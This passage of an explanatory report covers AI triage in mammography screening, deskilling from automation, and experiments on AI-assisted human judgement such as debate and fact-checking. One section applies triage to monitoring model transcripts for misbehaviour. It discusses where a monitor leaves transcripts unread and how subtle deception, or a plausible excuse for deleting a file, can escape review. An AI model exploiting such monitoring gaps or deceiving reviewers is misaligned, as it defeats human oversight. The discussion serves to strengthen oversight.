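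MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used an AI system to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) that the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading.

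In PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and a "safety net" alerted radiologists if they judged a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared women for whom at least one radiologist used this system with women for whom neither did.

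| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | – | – |

The PRAIM rates are statistically adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the system. Some preferred it for mammograms already tagged as normal, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. MASAI assigned women at random, so its results are stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement.

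The workload fell by 44% in MASAI, from 109,692 readings to 61,248. PRAIM did not remove any readings, but radiologists spent 43% less time on mammograms tagged as normal than on the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the workload would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

Finding more cancers is useful only if early detection helps the patients. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's latest results. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main aim of showing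 that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that AI-supported screening prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the false positive rate stayed the same.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, going by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may have been cancers that the next screening round would have found, and some may never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need. PRAIM's first report left interval cancers to later follow-up.

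A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist reading them. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), 31,301 women had their images assessed both by standard double reading and by this partly automated process. The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it recalled 14.8% more women.

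Both processes covered the same women, so the trial shows how much their errors overlapped. The counts in the table come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial.

| | Standard reading found it | Standard reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI process found it | 174 | 54 |
| AI process missed it | 24 | unknown |

The AI had rated 11 of the 24 missed cancers as low risk, so no radiologist saw them in that process. Radiologists read the other 13 cases with AI support but still missed the cancers. A hospital would have to accept missing these 24 cancers to find the 54 that standard reading missed.

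### Why dividing cases can work when advice fails

As an earlier section showed, a team beats the AI only if people correct more errors than they introduce. When the AI only advises, the doctor has to decide on each case whether to overrule it. Doctors find this hard, partly because they can't tell how much of the AI's estimate reflects what they have already seen. When a hospital divides cases between doctors and the AI, it decides once which kinds of cases to leave to the AI, using records of how thousands of earlier cases turned out.

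Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested the same AI on the same patients both as an adviser to radiologists and as a replacement for them on some cases. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its advice improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone did better still. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its estimate made theirs worse. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the first kind of case and give the second kind to radiologists, mostly without showing them the AI's estimate. For one lung abnormality, radiologists took part in 51% of cases under this policy if missing a diagnosis was considered harmful enough. The researchers calculated the policy from their experiment and did not try it in a hospital, where radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting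 only the hard cases.

The screening studies suggest why the easy cases are safe to hand over. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, about one in 7,700, so people could add very little there. The true number of cancers was probably somewhat higher, because the tag may have made radiologists less careful.

Dividing cases also gives radiologists a group of images in which cancer is much more common. This matters because searchers miss more targets when targets are rare (see the earlier section on monitoring). MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk scores partly for this reason, hoping they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

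Disagreements between two readings are more informative when neither reader sees the other's result. Human readers influence each other too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a British study, found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who was more experienced than they were. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that hid the AI's results from the radiologists so that they would not be influenced by them. A case with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it.

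PRAIM's safety net was a compromise, since radiologists got the AI's advice only after they had read the image and judged it normal. The alert appeared in 0.9% of examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 48% of those, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Even here, only about one in eleven alerts led to a diagnosis, but the alerts were rare, came with a marked location and concerned a serious disease. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right.

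MASAI and the Spanish trial combined sorting with advice, so they can't show how much each contributed. In MASAI, radiologists could also overrule the system. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 38.9% of them. Their decisions not to recall the rest helped keep false positives nearly equal in the two groups (772 and 765).

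All of this depends on reliable outcome data. Whoever chooses the score below which a case gets less attention can do so safely only if they know how many cancers fall below it. Breast screening gets this data from biopsies, cancer registries and a two-year wait during which many missed cancers come to light. Hospital staff using the sepsis system had no such data and saw one alarm at a time, so nobody recognised how poorly the system performed until researchers compared its alarms with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays.

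The data also have to be current. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system on Norwegian records. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that tested the upgrade only on cancers its radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, even though the new version was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed.

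### Sorting model transcripts

AI companies face a similar problem when they search transcripts of their models' actions for misbehaviour. As in Anthropic's system, described earlier, a monitor reads far more transcripts than people can, and most are harmless.

Under the advice design, a reviewer opens a transcript with the monitor's verdict and explanation at the top. The chest X-ray study suggests that the reviewer may then count the same evidence twice. For example, if the same passage makes both the reviewer and the monitor mildly suspicious, the reviewer may take the monitor's suspicion as confirmation. Similarly, if an agent gives a plausible excuse for deleting a file, both may accept it, and the monitor's approval will make the reviewer more confident without good reason.

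A laboratory that divides the work could copy the screening programmes. Two people would separately read the transcripts that the monitor rates most suspicious, one person would read those in the middle, and nobody would routinely read the rest. Reviewers would record a verdict before seeing the monitor's explanation. If they passed a transcript that the monitor rated highly suspicious, the system would show them the suspicious passage and prompt them to look again.

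It is hard to tell how much misbehaviour the unread transcripts contain. Suppose a monitor clears 90,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers read a random 1,000 of those cleared and find no misbehaviour. At 95% confidence, the cleared transcripts could still include up to about 270 bad ones. To show that there are fewer than ten, reviewers would have to read about 23,000 and find none. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise all the misbehaviour they read.

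Missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, but no one may ever notice a transcript in which a model misled its user. Laboratories can plant known examples to measure how many the monitor catches, with the limits discussed earlier. They would have to repeat the measurement whenever they changed the monitor or the monitored model, since either change could alter which transcripts go unread.

Dividing the work therefore makes the most sense for misbehaviour that leaves a checkable trace, such as an agent using a password without permission. Investigators can compare the monitor's ratings with access logs and set the threshold from the results. Subtle deception leaves no such record, so a laboratory can't know which transcripts are safe to skip. In those cases, it is better to use the ratings to decide which transcripts people read first, and to have people regularly read a random sample of the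 rest.

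## How people lose skills, or never learn them, when machines do the work

A reviewer who reads a random sample of transcripts can catch misbehaviour only if they know how to recognise it. People learn much of this by doing the work themselves, so when a machine takes over the work, they don't get that practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of this problem, using industrial plants and aircraft as examples. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The argument that this arrangement undermines itself has five steps:

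1. Physical skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner, overcorrecting until it swings back and forth around its target.
2. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, but they have less.
3. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people best remember what they use often. They gain it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
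4. The first people to monitor an automated plant learned by running it manually. Their successors will never have done so.
5. The company installed the automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet it expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice. The paper draws on earlier studies and examples and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly.

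Only the fifth step of the argument depends on speed, and only partly. An operator can't check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, but alignment researchers usually have hours or days to check a result, so they are better off in that respect.

Researchers often use "deskilling" for several different problems. A person may forget a skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but no longer bother to use it. These problems need different remedies. Someone who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault needs retraining, while someone who has stopped looking for faults needs a reason to look.

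### Which skills fade

Some skills last much longer than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off.

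The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival phase, they strayed from the assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and 5 of 48 without either aid, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves it on to each new leg of the route.

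| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment. The errors happened because pilots didn't keep checking where they were and what came next.

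Casner and colleagues also introduced faulty instruments and disabled the system that normally warns of such faults. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

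About every two minutes, an experimenter asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The less accurate pilots may have stopped following the flight whenever the computer was navigating, which would have left them without practice even though they were in the cockpit.

The study is small, and the pilots hadn't taken these tests earlier in their careers, so it can't show directly that their skills had declined. The experimenters also told the copilot not to point out errors, though a real copilot would. Still, the study suggests that a person can spend thousands of hours beside a machine without practising the thinking it does for them.

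### Doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared doctors' unaided work before and after their centres adopted AI. The 19 doctors worked at four Polish centres and had almost 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021, the centres began using software that marks possible growths on the video, but only on some days. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

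| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused this, the doctors had probably become less attentive. They probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, because they had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the software made doctors less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on.

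But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, and the study has no data on how long they took. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

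At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 points. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was 25.3%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether or not the doctors used AI. The doctors may have become less careful even when they had help, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

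Later evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not fall. It rose among those who started at 25% or higher and stayed about the same among the rest. However, some of the researchers had helped develop the AI software. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline.

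The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence that AI made them worse.

### Skills people never learn

The evidence that AI can stop people learning a skill in the first place is better, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with programmers learning Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

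According to Anthropic's account of the study, 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One of the two groups had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

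The group without AI made more mistakes during the task and had to fix them. Anthropic suggests that this is how they learned to debug.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and identified six ways in which participants used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
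| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People who let the AI write the code still learned if they then worked to understand it, though only two people did this.

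These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, we can conclude that it reduced learning on average, but not that the others would have learned more by asking better questions. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so we can't tell from it who would know more a year later.

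To study this over longer periods, researchers need to test people without AI under comparable conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) shows how hard this can be. Students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also had a different format and higher stakes, so the gap doesn't show how much AI affected their learning.

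### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, asking what was happening to their skills. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work.

Some Anthropic employees worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision". They needed coding skill to supervise Claude, but using Claude gave them less practice at coding. One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of irrelevant code, and that this reading teaches the engineer how the whole system works. Claude can go straight to the problem, so the engineer never learns this.

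Juniors may also be losing contact with experienced colleagues. A senior engineer said that juniors now came with questions less often, but also thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

Others saw little to worry about. One accepted that their skills were fading, but said they no longer needed those skills and could recover them if necessary. Another thought they had learned faster with AI because they could test more ideas.

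These survey responses are opinions, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. The responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part. The survey is most useful for identifying what to measure, such as how well people understand a system when they delegate most of their debugging.

### Learning from a stronger machine

Machines can also make people better at working without them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied more than 50,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could not until about 1989. The researchers compared how the two groups' ratings changed as each gained access.

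Access to computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average, a small gain that raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.516. This probably understates the benefit of training with a computer, because the average includes players in the region who never used one. Players benefited only if the computers of the time were stronger than they were, and those with fewer human opponents nearby benefited more.

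Players who had access to computers for training became worse at exploiting human blunders, probably because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do.

Professional Go players improved after machines overtook them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million professional moves played since 1950. The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and other superhuman programs became available.

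The players also improved on the roughly 60% of moves where they didn't play the program's top choice, and in positions so far into the game that they had almost certainly never seen them before. This suggests they had not simply memorised the program's moves. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other causes are possible, but the timing makes the programs a likely one.

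Chess and Go players have to make their own decisions in competition, so a machine helps them only if they learn something they can use without it. They can choose a move, see which move the machine ranks highest and work out why. A programmer who asks for finished code can complete the task without first trying it or working out why the code works. The most useful question is therefore whether people try the task themselves and later have to perform without help.

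This also explains why the same assistant can have opposite effects on skill. Researchers get practice at predicting experimental results if they make their own prediction and then ask a model to criticise it, but not if they ask the model for the prediction.

Learning from a machine is safer in games than in research, because the result of a game shows whether the machine's advice was good. If a model gives a researcher a plausible but wrong explanation of an experiment, the researcher may learn the mistake.

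### The skills that checking depends on

A reviewer needs several skills to check an experiment like those in the deception project described earlier. They have to read training code and find bugs that could inflate the score. They need to know roughly what score to expect from a model of that size, so that an implausibly good result makes them suspicious. They also have to judge whether a benchmark really measures honesty.

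It is probably safe for researchers to forget some routine parts of coding, such as the exact names of functions. The pilots' results suggest that it is riskier to stop tracking what an experiment is doing and to stop comparing sources of evidence. Flying is very different from research, so the comparison is loose, but the programmers' quiz results support the same conclusion. AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, which is also one of the main skills a reviewer needs.

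Many of today's senior researchers learned these skills by running experiments that failed and finding out why. If agents run the experiments and fix the failures, juniors will see mostly finished results. A laboratory may not notice for years that its juniors lack these skills, because its senior staff can still check the work.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 reviewers who can check experiments, 15% of them leave each year, and none of their replacements learns how. After five years, only about 9 of the original 20 will remain (20 × 0.85^5). If the team has also doubled in size, they will make up less than a quarter of it.

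### When losing a skill matters little

Losing a skill does little harm if a machine has become better than people at checking the work and people would add almost nothing to its checks. Programmers rarely read the machine code that their software is compiled into, and some of Anthropic's engineers expect that people will rarely read ordinary code either.

Whether a checking skill is worth keeping depends on how many more of the machine's missed errors a practised person would catch than an unpractised one. Suppose a model misses 50 serious flaws a year, of which a practised researcher would catch 20 and an unpractised one 5. Practice then leads to 15 more flaws being caught each year. If a better model misses only 5, of which a practised researcher would catch 1 and an unpractised one none, practice adds only one catch a year. The laboratory might reasonably stop paying for the practice,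 unless that one flaw could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

To make this calculation, the laboratory needs to know which errors the model misses. As with unread transcripts, it can find this out only for errors that leave something to check. A team whose judgement has declined may also find fewer of the model's errors and wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

Laboratories should therefore be willing to lose skills where they can test the machine's work independently, but should protect the skills they would need to judge the machine itself. Waiting to see whether those skills are needed is risky, because an experienced engineer may be able to recover a skill, but someone who never learned it would have to learn it from the beginning.

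### Practising without AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Similarly, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem themselves even when they know Claude could. Nobody has measured whether this keeps their skills up.

The colonoscopy studies suggest that regular work without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell, though perhaps for other reasons. The doctors in Okumura's study also kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate did not fall. Neither study compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who had none.

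The type of practice probably matters too. In the flight study, pilots whose regular training included puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than those whose training did not. Casner and colleagues think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. They also note that many pilots switch off the autopilot to stay sharp but keep following the flight director, which leaves out much of the skill they are trying to maintain. A researcher who writes code by hand but lets a model plan the experiment and interpret the result has the same problem.

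A laboratory could instead give researchers old experiments with known flaws and ask them to find the flaws without AI. The flaws should vary and, like planted bugs, resemble the agents' real mistakes. Afterwards, the researchers could compare their findings with those of a model and a senior colleague, which would give them feedback that ordinary review seldom provides.

Juniors need more of this than experienced staff, because they have to acquire the skill as well as keep it. They could run and debug some small experiments by themselves. On other projects they could use a model to explain concepts or criticise their attempts, which is closer to what the more successful programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's study. Working this way would take longer than delegating the work, so a laboratory that judges juniors only by their output would discourage it.

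Laboratories could also avoid the main weakness of the Polish study by testing people before they get a new tool and giving it to some teams later than others. If unaided performance fell only in the teams that had the tool, changes in workload or project difficulty would be less likely to explain the decline. The tests would have to cover interpretation and experimental design as well as coding, or they might miss the skills that reviewers need most.

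## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI outputs

A reviewer who can't judge a model's work alone might be able to with help from another model. Researchers have tested this idea since 2022, mostly by giving people difficult questions with known answers, adding some form of AI help, and counting how many they get right. These experiments are closer to alignment work than studies of pilots or radiologists are, because the help comes from language models and people are often judging a model's output.

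### Early optimism

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported an encouraging example of complementarity. People who consulted a language model through a simple chat window answered hard multiple-choice questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. This held for questions on specialist knowledge and questions about long reading passages.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues described CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code written by other models. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Such critics also sometimes invent problems, so a reviewer has to check the criticism as well as the code.

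Better AI critics may not make outputs easier to check overall. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models write better critiques but also produce outputs that are harder to critique.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. In most experiments, this consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

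Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues got better results from debate than from consultancy by letting debaters quote from a text that the human judge couldn't read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point out.

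When Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. So some of the earlier gain probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the consultant is wrong half the time and a judge who always trusts it will score 50%. Real models are usually right more often than that. A harder test is "open consultancy", in which the model argues for whichever answer it favours. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported that there was no known public test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

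*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 non-experts as judges, split across five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

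The debate group began below chance, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was only about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, and with 80 to 90 people in each group, that difference could be random variation. The judges would also have done much better by asking a model. Five commercial models, all weaker than the debater, answered between 84% and 93% of the questions correctly before they saw any debate. Debate helped people correct false beliefs, which is augmentation, but the result fell far short of complementarity.

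Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps weaker AI models judge stronger ones on coding and logic problems. A "proposer" gave an answer and a "critic" said whether it agreed. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

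A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. If this also holds for people, reviewers could skip a long debate and spend the time checking one good objection.

### Fact-checking with evidence but no verdict

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking of AI output, which AI companies already pay people to do. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the reference answers. An AI rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

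The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters averaged 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several raters was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

People nevertheless did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (62% or lower). The human majority got 71.3% of these right, and the AI got 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people's advantage of about 11 points applied to only 15% of the sentences.

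Jain and colleagues then tried to help people with those 280 sentences. They compared unaided raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
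| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI when it was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong and made errors they would otherwise have avoided. Adding a confidence score to the full output didn't prevent this, and raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also became less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did not reduce accuracy in those cases by a statistically significant amount. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance.

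A rater who sees a quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence, and the quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. A verdict lets the rater skip that decision. Adding the AI's reasoning makes the verdict more persuasive, because the AI writes it to support whichever verdict it reached. Even a low confidence score, such as 60%, implies that the AI's answer is more likely right than wrong, so it does little to help the rater find the sentences in a hard set that the AI got wrong.

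Showing people two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate, avoided overreliance but didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. Raters who saw both outputs had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, and they may have ignored it.

In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, routing combined with evidence-only help reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters in the first experiment. Some of this two-point gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

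A later round of the study supports this suspicion. By then, unaided individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing to unaided people gave 90.3%, and routing to people with evidence gave 90.5%, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference. The AI's full output with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

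The benefit of routing is better established, because it appeared in both rounds. Its size may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

### Looking for support for the AI's answer

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two studies using questions that took longer to check than a single factual sentence. The questions covered surgery and other medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's initial answer was right 75% of the time, but told participants only that the AI was right most of the time.

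In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's initial answer every time. The half who had also read arguments by the model for both answers scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, a difference too small to count as an overall benefit. But those who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

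Participants sometimes caught the model's errors by asking the same question in different ways until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or on one that deceives competently. In 20 of the 72 cases in which participants overcame a wrong initial answer, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

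The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test the answer. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

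Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The comparison is rough because this group was so small, but it gives no sign that GPT-4's answers improved accuracy.

After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Suppose an answer to a legal question makes five claims, and only the one that decides the question is false. Someone who confirms three of the true claims may become surer of the conclusion, although none of those claims bears on whether it is right.

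Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, which an earlier section recommended, did not prevent this. Participants in both studies had to give their own probabilities first, but they were mostly guessing, so they had no reason to defend their first answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on the specialist knowledge questions, wrong answers tended to follow longer conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

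That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates the model's reasoning. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 10 questions, including 5 that the model gets wrong, the pair scores 80. The gain disappears once a better model answers those 5 correctly too.

The reanalysis doesn't prove this explanation, because hard questions could produce the same pattern by causing both long conversations and wrong answers. On the reading questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy, so the explanation doesn't account for the gain there. Still, it shows why experiments on how well people judge a model should use questions that participants can't already answer.

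### Routing and assistance across many tasks

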